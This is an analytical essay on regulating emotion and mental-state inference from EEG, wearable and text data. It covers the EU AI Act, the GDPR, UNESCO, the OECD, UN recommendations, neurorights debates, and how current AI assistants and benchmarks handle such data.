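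*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the ban. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act's preamble bases the ban mainly on an imbalance of power, which makes it hard for workers and students to refuse, and on weak science. It cites emotion recognition's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. These shortcomings correspond to three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set out in their review of facial expressions.

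The ban covers only inferring emotions from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes EEG, heartbeats, eye movements and typing rhythm in this category, but not the content of written text. An employer therefore can't infer from the way employees type that they are angry, but this ban doesn't stop it from using a language model to estimate their mood from the words in their messages.

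The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out a possible weakness in this interpretation. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if it can identify someone, and the AI Act's preamble says to interpret its own definition in light of the GDPR's. If a court adopted the narrower definition, a wristband that inferred stress from the pulse might escape the ban because its readings couldn't identify the wearer. The Commission's broader reading seems more sensible, because an emotion test can harm an employee whether or not the data could identify them.

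The table shows how the Commission's guidelines treat some typical uses.

| Use | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks employees' anger from their voices | Yes | It infers emotions at work |
| A call centre tracks customers' anger from their voices | No | The customers are not at work |
| A university tracks where students look during an online exam | No | It doesn't infer emotions |
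| The same exam software also detects anxiety | Yes | It infers emotions in education |
| A school infers pupils' interest and attention | Yes | The Commission treats this as emotion recognition |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes | The medical exception doesn't cover it |
| An alarm detects a driver's fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| An employer detects high stress in someone operating a dangerous machine | No | The safety exception can apply |

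The entry on attention matters most for EEG headbands, since focus scores are among their main selling points. On the Commission's reading, an EU school couldn't use the attention headbands that BrainCo supplied in China. A manufacturer could argue that concentration is a cognitive state and not an emotion, because the Act's preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger and shame but not attention. The Commission already says that the list is not exhaustive and that "emotion" has a wide meaning.

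It is also unclear what employees may do with their own scores. The Commission would let call-centre staff use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach human resources and don't affect their employment. Emotiv's original idea of showing office workers their own attention and stress data might qualify. But the Commission says employers can't justify general stress monitoring on health or safety grounds.

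The exceptions are narrow. For therapeutic uses, the system must be a medical device with a CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU requirements. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer must check whether a less intrusive method would work, and can't reuse the data to judge someone's performance. Member states can pass stricter laws to protect workers.

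### Why fatigue and pain are treated differently from anger

The Act's preamble classes pain and fatigue as physical states, so a system that infers them doesn't count as emotion recognition. This exclusion is defensible for the preamble's example, an alarm for tired pilots or drivers, because drowsiness is easier to check than anger and a missed warning can kill people.

The case is weaker for pain, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they hurt. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as a sensory and emotional experience. The labels used to train a pain detector can therefore have the same problem as those used to train an anger detector.

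The exclusion also applies regardless of the employer's purpose. A warehouse that ranked workers by fatigue to decide whom to dismiss would fall outside this ban, although data protection law could still stop it. Because the same EEG changes might accompany tiredness or boredom, a company could try to avoid the ban by renaming its score. The Commission has warned that companies can't avoid the ban in a similar way, by calling an emotion an "attitude".

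It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the article containing the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering both, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording seems to leave intentions out. Its example is software that uses employees' faces on video calls to predict whether they plan to resign.

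### Traits inferred from biometric data

Article 5(1)(g) bans AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. An app that used eye movements to guess whether its users were gay would be illegal even if they used it at home and consented to it. The Commission emphasizes that the ban can cover a system that is merely claimed to infer such a trait, for example religion from someone's face, so the developer can't defend it by showing that it doesn't work.

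The ban doesn't cover certain uses in law enforcement or the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, for example to check that every ethnic group is represented. It also depends on the data used, so this article prohibits guessing someone's politics from photographs of their face but not from their social media activity.

The list doesn't include health, age or pregnancy, so the article doesn't prohibit a watch app from estimating whether its wearer is depressed or pregnant.

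### Duties for permitted emotion recognition

The Act classes emotion recognition outside the two banned settings as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training and test data, provide for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The accuracy requirement could be particularly useful for headsets and watches, whose makers often publish incomplete results.

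These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for emotion recognition is December 2, 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The amendment did not postpone the bans.

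It also didn't postpone the duty to notify people. Since August 2, 2026, organizations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorization have had to tell the people exposed to it, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* and the National Law Review explain. Some systems that the law permits for investigating crime are exempt. A shop that estimates customers' moods must therefore tell them that the system is operating, but this duty doesn't require it to tell them what the system concluded or how often it is wrong.

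The high-risk rules could also affect general-purpose assistants. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, draft guidance advises developers who want to avoid the stricter duties to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. This gives developers a reason to prohibit emotion recognition in their usage policies.

### Inferred health data under the GDPR

The GDPR binds organizations in the EU and foreign companies that sell to people there. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. Health data includes any personal data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health, even if it doesn't come from a doctor.

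Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest that the EU's protection of sensitive data covers many inferences. In 2022, the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company wanted to obtain it. In 2024, it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine.

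On this reasoning, a watch company that labels a user "likely depressed" is handling health data even if the user is well. The company would normally need the user's explicit consent. An employer would have difficulty relying on consent, because it must be freely given and an employee may be afraid to refuse. It is less clear whether a pulse recording counts as health data before anyone has used it to estimate depression.

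A focus or mood score is personal data even if it reveals nothing about health, and a regulator can still object to it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority did not treat the voice data as biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR, but found that the bank had violated several of the regulation's basic principles. The GDPR can therefore restrict emotion recognition that the AI Act permits, such as a bank's analysis of its customers' emotions.

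### Advice to the Commission on neuro-AI

On September 8, 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission, published a non-binding statement on systems that combine AI with neurotechnology.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting individuals' data isn't enough. It says governments should look at the whole "infrastructure", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that work together to interpret or influence the mind. Suppose a company uses recordings from a meditation headband to train a decoder, then licenses the decoder to an advertiser. The people who see the advertisements might never have worn the headband, so rules about each person's own data could miss much of the harm.

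The group is particularly concerned about feedback loops, in which a system estimates someone's mental state, changes what it shows them and measures their response. It compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models. The evidence for this comparison is thin so far, because pretraining has improved EEG decoders only a little. The group acknowledges that capabilities are uneven and says regulation should be proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

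### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology at their General Conference in Samarkand in November 2025. It took effect on November 12, according to the announcement reprinted in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), which calls it the first global framework on the subject. Governments are expected to consider the recommendation and report on what they have done, but it is not a treaty and they don't have to change their laws. UNESCO will offer technical help to those that want to, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*.

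UNESCO advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people except for treatment, because their brains are still developing. It also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. Unlike the EU's ban, this advice doesn't cover a camera that infers anger from a face, because that isn't neurotechnology. But it does cover headsets that monitor productivity without inferring any emotion, which the EU's ban leaves out.

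The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that is separate from the UN, published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. The paper is policy analysis and has no legal force. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, it includes a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally divided their data into four types: physiological, non-physiological, inferred, and ancillary (such as technical information about the device). An AI model's estimate of someone's emotions would be inferred data.

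The OECD recommends that governments clarify how the law classifies neurodata and which company is responsible when several handle it. It also recommends common technical standards, secure ways to share data and more international cooperation. Its analysts argue against a single rule for all neurotechnology because the risks depend on context and purpose. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, instead wants the law to treat all neural data, and inferences from it, as sensitive from the start.

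Genser also noticed that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none mentioned data protection authorities. Sixteen companies are a small sample, but this suggests a serious gap. For products that aren't medical devices, such as the Emotiv headset in Chile, a data protection authority may be the only regulator able to examine what the company infers.

### Brain evidence in police stations and courts

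Since the 2000s, police in India have used a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a related brain test violates their right not to incriminate themselves. Police can still test people who consent, and Inside BCI (2026) reports that some suspects request the test to try to clear their names.

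UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in their justice systems. This includes brain-based lie detection, predictions about people, and decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. He makes the recommendation in *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351), a report to the General Assembly dated August 27, 2026. The report's recommendations are not binding and set no deadline.

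Guterres recommends safeguards for voluntary tests rather than a ban. People should have an independent lawyer, full information about the risks and the right to withdraw consent, and courts should examine any claim of consent very carefully. These conditions matter because a suspect in custody may agree to a test out of fear that refusing will look like guilt. He also recommends an independent scientific review before a court admits evidence from neurotechnology. The review would check, among other things, whether the method works for the kind of person tested. The P300 recognition test would probably have difficulty passing such a review.

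The EU's rules are more permissive. The ban on inferring emotions doesn't generally protect suspects, because a police interview is neither work nor education for them. The AI Act classifies polygraphs and similar AI tools for law enforcement as high-risk, so police may use them if other laws allow it.

The report also warns that governments could obtain recordings from consumer devices, such as gaming or wellness headsets, or introduce them as evidence, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). A ban on coercive testing might not apply, because the owner would have worn the headset voluntarily. Guterres separately asks states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection and set clear limits on its storage, sale and reuse, which would be more relevant here. That recommendation might not cover a watch's stress score, even if prosecutors used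 the score to argue that a suspect was agitated on the night of a crime.

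## Should rules attach to the signal, the inference or the use?

Lawmakers can restrict brain recordings, inferences about a person's mind, or particular uses of those inferences. Recordings from consumer headsets differ from other personal data mainly in degree, so a law that covers only those recordings misses much of the problem. Rules about inferences cover more but have no obvious limit. Rules about uses address the harm most directly, but they may take effect only after the data has reached someone who shouldn't have it.

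To compare these options, suppose three apps label the same woman "probably depressed". One uses EEG from her headband, one uses weeks of data from her watch, and one uses her messages. Her employer obtains the label and decides not to promote her.

None of these sources supports a confident claim about one person. The most striking EEG result for depression comes from a single dataset, and the watch models from Google and Apple had AUCs between about 0.73 and 0.80. In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to predict which of them had depression diagnoses in their medical records, with an AUC of 0.69. The label would harm the woman in the same way whichever app produced it.

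### Protecting brain data as a special kind

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They used "cognitive liberty" mainly to mean the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. The right to mental integrity would protect people from harmful interference with their brains, and the right to psychological continuity would protect them from unwanted changes to their personality. In the same year, Yuste and colleagues argued in *Nature* that people should have a right to keep their neural data private, and compared possible rules to laws against selling human organs.

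Advocates of special protection for neural data argue that because the brain produces the mind, a recording of brain activity may reveal things a person has never expressed. They also argue that people have less control over their brain activity than over what they say, and that nobody knows what a future decoder might extract from a recording made today. They conclude that if existing law doesn't deal with these risks, neural data needs its own protection from the moment a device records it.

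Some advocates overstate the first premise. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's *Mental privacy* includes inner language among the things consumer devices can infer from scalp recordings. But even with a 128-channel laboratory cap, decoders of silently recalled sentences did only slightly better on EEG than on noise.

A rule about neural data has practical advantages that don't depend on such claims. A company knows whether its product records EEG, so it can tell in advance whether the rule applies. The rule also takes effect before anyone can leak or sell the recording.

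### Protecting inferences from any source

Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, start from the premise that a recording is sensitive because of what someone can infer from it. Heart rate and eye movements also allow inferences about mental states, so they conclude that a law that protects EEG should protect those too. They propose a category, cognitive biometric data, that covers neural data and other biometric sensor data that someone could process to infer mental states. Companies would need consent in advance, could collect only what a stated purpose required, and would have to secure the data and let people see, correct and delete it.

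Magee and colleagues also reviewed the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, headsets and fitness wearables. Six said they might use personal data for marketing, and two of those indicated that this included biometric data. Another article called *Beyond neural data*, by Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), also calls for protection from mental and health inferences across technologies. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in laws that don't single out brain devices.

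The word "could" makes the limits of the category uncertain. Step counts contributed to Apple's depression model, so a pedometer might fall into it. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification have similar uncertainties, and that regulators can issue guidance on doubtful kinds of data. This is reasonable, but the regulators would have to judge research in which many results fail when tested on new people. A broad category also attracts opposition. According to Magee and colleagues, lobbying narrowed Colorado's definition of biological data to data used for identification.

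The category is also too narrow for the woman in the example. It would cover the data from her headband and watch, but probably not her messages, because words aren't biometric data.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protection for neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because so much other data reveals mental activity. His example in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) is the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins to infer that customers were pregnant. The customers knew that the shop could see what they bought, but not that it was working out who was pregnant.

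Solove concludes that consent can't give people real control if a company can later infer things that its privacy notice never mentioned. He also concludes that if ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts, deciding which data to classify as sensitive becomes nearly impossible. Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. For example, he cites a study that inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy, which would mean being wrong about one person in three. But his argument doesn't require high accuracy, since a company can still act on a poor guess.

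In a 2024 article, Solove argued that privacy law should focus on use, harm and risk instead of types of data. His argument is also a problem for rules based on cognitive biometrics, because if a shopping basket can reveal a pregnancy, no list of sensors will cover every sensitive inference.

### Regulating uses

The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an essay by José M. Muñoz, applies a similar idea to brain research. The same EEG recording can help a scientist study epilepsy or an employer reject an applicant. A strict rule about the recording hinders both, but a rule about its use can stop the employer without hindering the scientist. Muñoz argues that this approach would protect the people whose data is used without halting research.

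Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in the Emotiv case. The case fits Muñoz's argument fairly well, because the Chilean court objected largely to how Emotiv used the recordings and not to the act of recording.

Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, base their approach on contextual integrity. This is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that an information flow is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A norm of this kind specifies five things:

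- who sends the information
- who receives it
- whom it describes
- what type of information it is
- the conditions under which it may flow, such as confidentiality

Suppose the woman's watch sends an estimate of depression to her doctor, in confidence, for her treatment. If the watch company sends the same estimate to her employer, the recipient and the conditions change. In Nissenbaum's method, that change is a warning, and the next step is to judge whether the new flow of information harms the purposes of the original setting. Here it does, because patients who expect their employers to find out may hide their symptoms from their doctors.

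The theory can also explain why making an inference may be wrong even if no data leaves the company. Someone who shares their pulse to track their fitness has not shared an estimate of their mental health, which is a different type of information.

But Susser and Cabrera acknowledge that the theory can't settle disagreements about which norms are right, and that society has no established norms for brain data. People must therefore judge directly whether a new flow of brain data is harmful, which is what they disagree about. Established norms can also be bad. In an office where everyone is used to monitoring, a headset that tracks workers' focus might seem normal.

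Use-based rules are also hard to enforce. The woman may never learn why she wasn't promoted, so a ban on using the label would help her little unless someone could inspect the employer's decisions. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) discusses a related principle, that people should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge automated decisions that materially affect them. It also warns that treating neural data as property could make handing it over a normal condition of getting a job or insurance.

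The table shows whether each approach would protect the woman from her employer.

| What the law restricts | EEG headband | Watch | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural data | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Cognitive biometric data | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Inferences about mental health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of such inferences in promotion decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Restricting uses is more selective than restricting signals or inferences. A ban on using a depression label in promotion decisions, for example, still lets an employee ask an app to warn her privately about signs of depression. But the ban doesn't protect her if hackers steal her recordings, which would take a rule about how companies store them. Lawmakers can combine the approaches by banning the most harmful uses whatever the source, requiring consent for health inferences, and setting security standards for raw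 recordings.

### Do brain data differ in kind?

Being involuntary doesn't set brain activity apart from other signals. People can't easily control their pulse or pupils either, and much of their online behaviour is habitual. Susser and Cabrera add that behaviour is currently harder to hide than brain activity, because phones and websites record it constantly while a headset records only when someone wears it. People can also influence some brain responses, as volunteers did when they defeated P300 tests by wiggling a toe.

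Closeness to thought is a better argument, but it doesn't apply equally to all brain data. An EEG recording indicates nothing about depression until a decoder interprets it, while a message in which someone writes that they feel hopeless is much closer to the thought. Susser and Cabrera distinguish brain-reading, which measures the brain, from mind-reading, which finds out what someone thinks or feels, and either can happen without the other.

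The strongest evidence that brain data differ in kind from other personal data comes from brain implants. Kunz and colleagues tested a decoder that picked up numbers participants seemed to be counting silently and had not expressed in any message. This supports special protection for unexpressed thoughts, but not the claim that a headband's focus score is more intimate than a diary.

Better models could also reveal more from other stored data, since a company can reanalyse old messages, pulse recordings or DNA. But no future model can recover information that the sensor never captured, which limits what anyone will learn from today's four-electrode recordings. Brain data can reveal identity, but so can other data. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which a computer identified volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brain responses to acronyms. Head and hand movements in virtual reality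 can identify people just as accurately.

Ienca and Andorno acknowledge that interrogation and lie detectors threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners, but argue that neurotechnology gives much greater access to neural processes. They describe this as a difference in degree. A large enough difference in degree can justify new rules, as it did with computer databases. But the rules should then depend on what a device can reveal, and today's headbands reveal far less than implants.

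### Would new neurorights weaken existing rights?

Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, argues that the five rights proposed by Yuste's Neurorights Initiative should not become law. He worries about rights inflation, in which adding too many human rights makes all of them less effective. He also argues that existing rights are deliberately general so that courts can apply them to technologies their drafters did not foresee. He thinks supporters of a new right should first identify a case that existing law would decide wrongly.

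New rights also have drawbacks. Bublitz warns that strict protection for neural data could obstruct useful research, and that a strong right to mental privacy could keep evidence out of criminal trials. Elected lawmakers can't easily correct such effects, because human rights limit what a majority can do.

He also criticises the emphasis on the brain. Neuroessentialism is the assumption that the real explanation of thought and behaviour always lies in the brain. Neuroexceptionalism is the belief that brain data is fundamentally unlike other personal information. *Neurorights in the Constitution* finds neuroessentialism in arguments that protecting brain activity amounts to protecting humanity itself.

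Ienca and Andorno, who support new rights, agree that rights inflation is a danger. They use tests that scholars have proposed for avoiding it, such as whether a new right is precise and does more than repeat existing ones. They also point to genetics, where international declarations adapted the rights to privacy and non-discrimination and recognized a new right not to know one's own genetic information. According to Spichak, the Neurorights Foundation examined seven human rights treaties and concluded that they did not protect brain data sufficiently.

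The genetic precedent is equally good evidence that new rights are possible and that existing ones can adapt. Mental privacy has trouble passing the test that a new right shouldn't repeat an existing one, because human rights law already protects privacy. The lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that calling for new rights can give companies "a free pass", since it implies that current law doesn't cover what they are doing. She would rather test existing rights in court first. Susser and Cabrera also worry that a separate campaign for brain privacy divides people who could work together for stronger privacy law.

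The critics of new human rights have the better argument, at least until supporters can name cases that existing rights can't resolve. But their argument doesn't count against ordinary legislation. Bublitz himself wants workable regulations, and *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) leaves open whether neurorights are new rights or new interpretations of old ones. A consumer law can require consent for brain recordings without settling that question.

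### Freedom of thought and the right to privacy

Human rights law already gives some protection to the mind. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, allows governments to limit how people express their beliefs but not their freedom of thought. Even an emergency cannot justify punishing someone for an unexpressed opinion. The right to privacy is weaker, because Article 17 prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference. A judge can authorize police to read a suspect's messages, for example.

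Ienca and Andorno illustrate mental privacy with a *Star Trek* novel in which Captain Kirk wants a telepath to find a spy among his visitors. The law in the story calls mental privacy inalienable but allows the authorities to override it with due process. Mental privacy in the story is therefore more like the right to privacy than like absolute freedom of thought.

An absolute right to freedom of thought has to be narrow. If it prohibited every inference about the mind, a court couldn't consider whether a killing was intentional, and a driver's employer couldn't use a drowsiness alarm. A more workable version would stop governments from forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing people for their thoughts or using coercion to change what people think. The UN Human Rights Committee has already said that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

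An estimate of depression mostly falls outside this narrow right to freedom of thought, because depression is a health condition, not an opinion. The woman would therefore usually have to rely on privacy, health and employment law, whichever app produced the estimate. Freedom of thought would be more relevant if police forced her to wear a headset to find out what she believed or remembered.

*Habeas Cogitationem* (Muñoz and Marinaro, 2025) proposes a writ, or court order, to enforce freedom of thought against neurotechnology. The name echoes habeas corpus, which lets a court decide whether a person's detention is lawful. Such an order could help a suspect who knows that police are about to test their brain, but it would be much less useful to an employee who doesn't know that her employer has a label describing her as depressed.

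## What do today's assistants do with such data, and what rules do their developers set?

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now draw on their users' watch data and medical records. They can do useful calculations with this data but are less reliable at judging what the results mean for a particular person. Given an EEG recording as raw numbers, they do little better than guessing on most tasks, though they can write code that analyses it much better. Several developers restrict emotion recognition and the inference of sensitive traits, but their rules give little guidance on what an assistant should do when people ask about their own data.

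### How the data reaches an assistant

The simplest way to give an assistant such data is to attach it to a message, either as an exported file, such as an EEG recording or a year of pulse readings, or as a screenshot of a chart. The assistant usually can't tell whether the data is the user's or someone else's, such as an employee's.

The second route is a linked health account. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the service as a separate space for health conversations. Days later, Anthropic let paying Claude subscribers in the US connect Apple Health, Android Health Connect and two services that hold lab results and medical records. One of those two services, HealthEx, gathers a patient's records in one place and lets the patient control access, according to Fortune (2026).

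OpenAI ended the separation when it opened the service to US adults in July. Over 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so ChatGPT can now use connected data in any conversation. It asks for permission each time by default, but users can choose to always allow access. The service became available on Android in November, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026).

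OpenAI promises not to use connected health data, or conversations that draw on it, to train its foundation models or target advertising. If a user disconnects an account, the company deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the chat history stays until the user deletes those chats. If someone asks whether their sleep suggests depression and then disconnects their watch, the assistant's inference may therefore remain in the chat after the sleep data is deleted.

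OpenAI also warns that some manufacturers' proprietary scores may not transfer through Apple Health. ChatGPT might then receive a wearer's heart rate but not the manufacturer's stress score, and would have to make its own estimate if the wearer asked about stress.

The third route is a coach built into the device maker's own app. The wristband company Whoop launched one in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google has since built one into Fitbit with Gemini. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such coaches as potentially able to spot subtle trends in personal data. A manufacturer can also give its coach predictions from specialised models. When Narayanswamy and colleagues tested this with SensorFM, they listed the model's predictions in the prompt alongside the person's age, weight and sleep averages, and instructed the chatbot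 to base its answers on them. Such a coach could state a weak prediction of depression with confidence unless its developers make it include the uncertainty.

The fourth route is an agent that looks up data and runs its own analysis. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a typical loop in which the agent works out which measurements a question requires, queries the wearable database, checks whether it has enough information, and then either answers or looks for more. Agents need tools partly because months of raw readings don't fit in a language model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. *HiMe* (2026) is an open-source platform that lets people run such an agent on their own hardware with live data from their devices.

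An agent that can run code can build a decoder even if its language model can't interpret the signal directly. It could train one on a folder of EEG recordings and the wearer's ratings of their own focus, much as Haruvi and colleagues did. A rule against naming someone's emotion from their EEG would therefore achieve little if the assistant would still write and run code that does so. If the agent let data leak between the training and test sets, it could also report near-perfect accuracy for a decoder that fails on new people.

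### How well they interpret watch data

Google ran the most thorough test so far. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a system with one agent to analyse data, one to supply medical knowledge and one to coach the user. They tested it with Fitbit data, blood tests and questionnaires from a study of 1,165 people. The system used models from the Gemini 2 family, which is now several generations old.

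The data agent writes a plan for answering a question such as "am I getting more fit?" and then turns it into code. Its plans scored 76% on a rubric written by experts, compared with 54% for Gemini alone. The largest difference was in checking whether there was enough data to answer the question, where the agent scored 67% and Gemini alone scored 5%. This matters for mental-state inference because people take their watches off, and if an analysis doesn't account for the gaps, missing data may look like a change in behaviour. The agent's code passed 76% of tests at the first attempt, compared with 58% for Gemini's. After up to five rounds of correction, the agent's code passed 79%.

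Five clinicians also judged health summaries that the medical agent wrote for 30 participants. They rated 65% of the agent's summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of Gemini's. They considered 15% of the agent's summaries mildly harmful and 2% moderately to severely harmful.

In live conversations with the full system, health experts saw an average improvement of 17% over simpler agents, while ordinary users saw 5%. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether an assistant has interpreted their data well. The users in these conversations were judging data from a study participant with similar health conditions rather than their own. None of these tests measured whether the system could correctly identify stress, low mood or any other mental state.

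An informal test of the commercial products gave worse results. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a Washington Post columnist describes giving ChatGPT Health data on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asking it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and said he was at very low risk of a heart attack. When he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D, and when he repeated the question, it varied between F and B. Claude's grade varied between C and B−.

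Both assistants relied on the watch's estimate of maximum oxygen uptake, which independent researchers have found can be an average of 13% too low. ChatGPT also gave weight to heart-rate variability and missed that his resting heart rate had jumped whenever he bought a new watch. It sometimes forgot his age and sex.

One person ran this test in January, before the July relaunch and its newer models, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings. But the variation is still a serious problem, because the data hadn't changed between questions. If an assistant's estimate of someone's stress varied as much, the person could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

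Assistants can also make sensitive inferences that are wrong, as a journalist reports in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*. Apple's specialised model could detect pregnancy from watch data fairly well, but a general assistant with similar data may not be able to.

Existing benchmarks don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks that test language models on health data people collect about themselves. Most tasks involved analysing data already collected. Few dealt with earlier decisions, such as what to track and how, although mistakes at that stage affect everything that follows.

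### Reading EEG, with and without code

In *EEGProbe*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models can interpret EEG directly. They converted recordings into long lists of numbers, one list per channel, and asked 11 models 620 questions about them. The models had no special training for the task and couldn't use their optional reasoning modes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 41.6%. The table shows its results on tasks for which the score from guessing is known.

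| Task | Guessing (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Best of 11 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25 | 28 | 40 |
| Sleep stage | 25 | 34 | 36 |
| Imagined movement | 25 | 34 | 34 |
| Seizure or no seizure | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| P300 | 50 | 56 | 62 |
| Which picture the person saw | 25 | 24 | 36 |
| Which text the person read | 25 | 18 | 34 |

Each of these tasks had only 50 questions, so 28% on emotion is not evidence of ability. Even the 40% may be luck, since it was the best of 11 scores and came from GPT-4.1 mini, one of the older models. On seizures, seven models scored exactly 50%, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

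Zhu and colleagues' choice of questions may have lowered the scores somewhat. They removed any question that at least one of four language models answered correctly without seeing the EEG. This filter excluded questions with obvious clues, but also questions the models got right by luck, leaving questions whose answers such models tend not to guess.

*BrainBench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models EEG recordings and instructions for 172 kinds of analysis. In one setting the models wrote and ran their own Python code, and in the other they used ready-made EEG tools. Claude Opus 5 got the highest score, 76 out of 100, using its own code, and scored 72 with the tools. Most of the other models did better with the tools. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 57 with its own code and 74 with the tools.

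These scores mainly reflect whether a model carried out an analysis correctly. In one sleep task, the model had to calculate how often a sleeper's blood oxygen dropped, and Zhou and colleagues compared its answer with a fixed script's output. A model can get full marks for calculating someone's alpha power without determining whether that person was calm. One part of the benchmark does cover recognizing emotion, workload and fatigue, but it combines this with other work, such as comparing features of the signal.

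The models also did poorly on longer analyses. On sleep tasks, their average score with the tools fell from 91 on easy ones to 36 on hard ones. Both benchmarks were run with reasoning switched off, and when Zhou and colleagues turned it on for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, its scores improved. Current models with reasoning would probably do better on both benchmarks. For mental states, though, accuracy may be limited by the signal rather than the model, because even decoders trained specifically on EEG do poorly at recognizing emotion in people whose data they weren't trained on.

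### What developers prohibit

Developers publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, and other documents that describe how the model itself should behave. A customer can break a usage policy without the model refusing anything.

OpenAI gives its customers a list of practices the EU prohibits, including inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. OpenAI's general usage policies, as revised in October 2025, extended the ban on emotion inference, with the same exceptions, to customers everywhere. They also prohibited classifying people by their biometric data to infer sensitive attributes.

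Anthropic's usage policy is broader in one respect, because it prohibits building emotion recognition systems in any setting, not just work and education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bars customers from collecting or misusing private information, including neural data, without permission. A company that used Claude to run a mood-tracking headband for shoppers would probably violate the policy. It is less clear whether the policy covers someone who asks Claude if their pulse last night suggests stress, because a single question hardly counts as a "system".

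A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which set rules for customers using OpenAI's models, went further still. It prohibited attempts to infer people's emotional states from their "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics". Read literally, this would have covered estimating stress from a pulse, even if the person wearing the sensor had asked for it.

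The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has no separate rule about emotions. It prohibits using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, and monitoring people without their consent. These rules place few limits on an app whose users have consented to both the data use and the monitoring.

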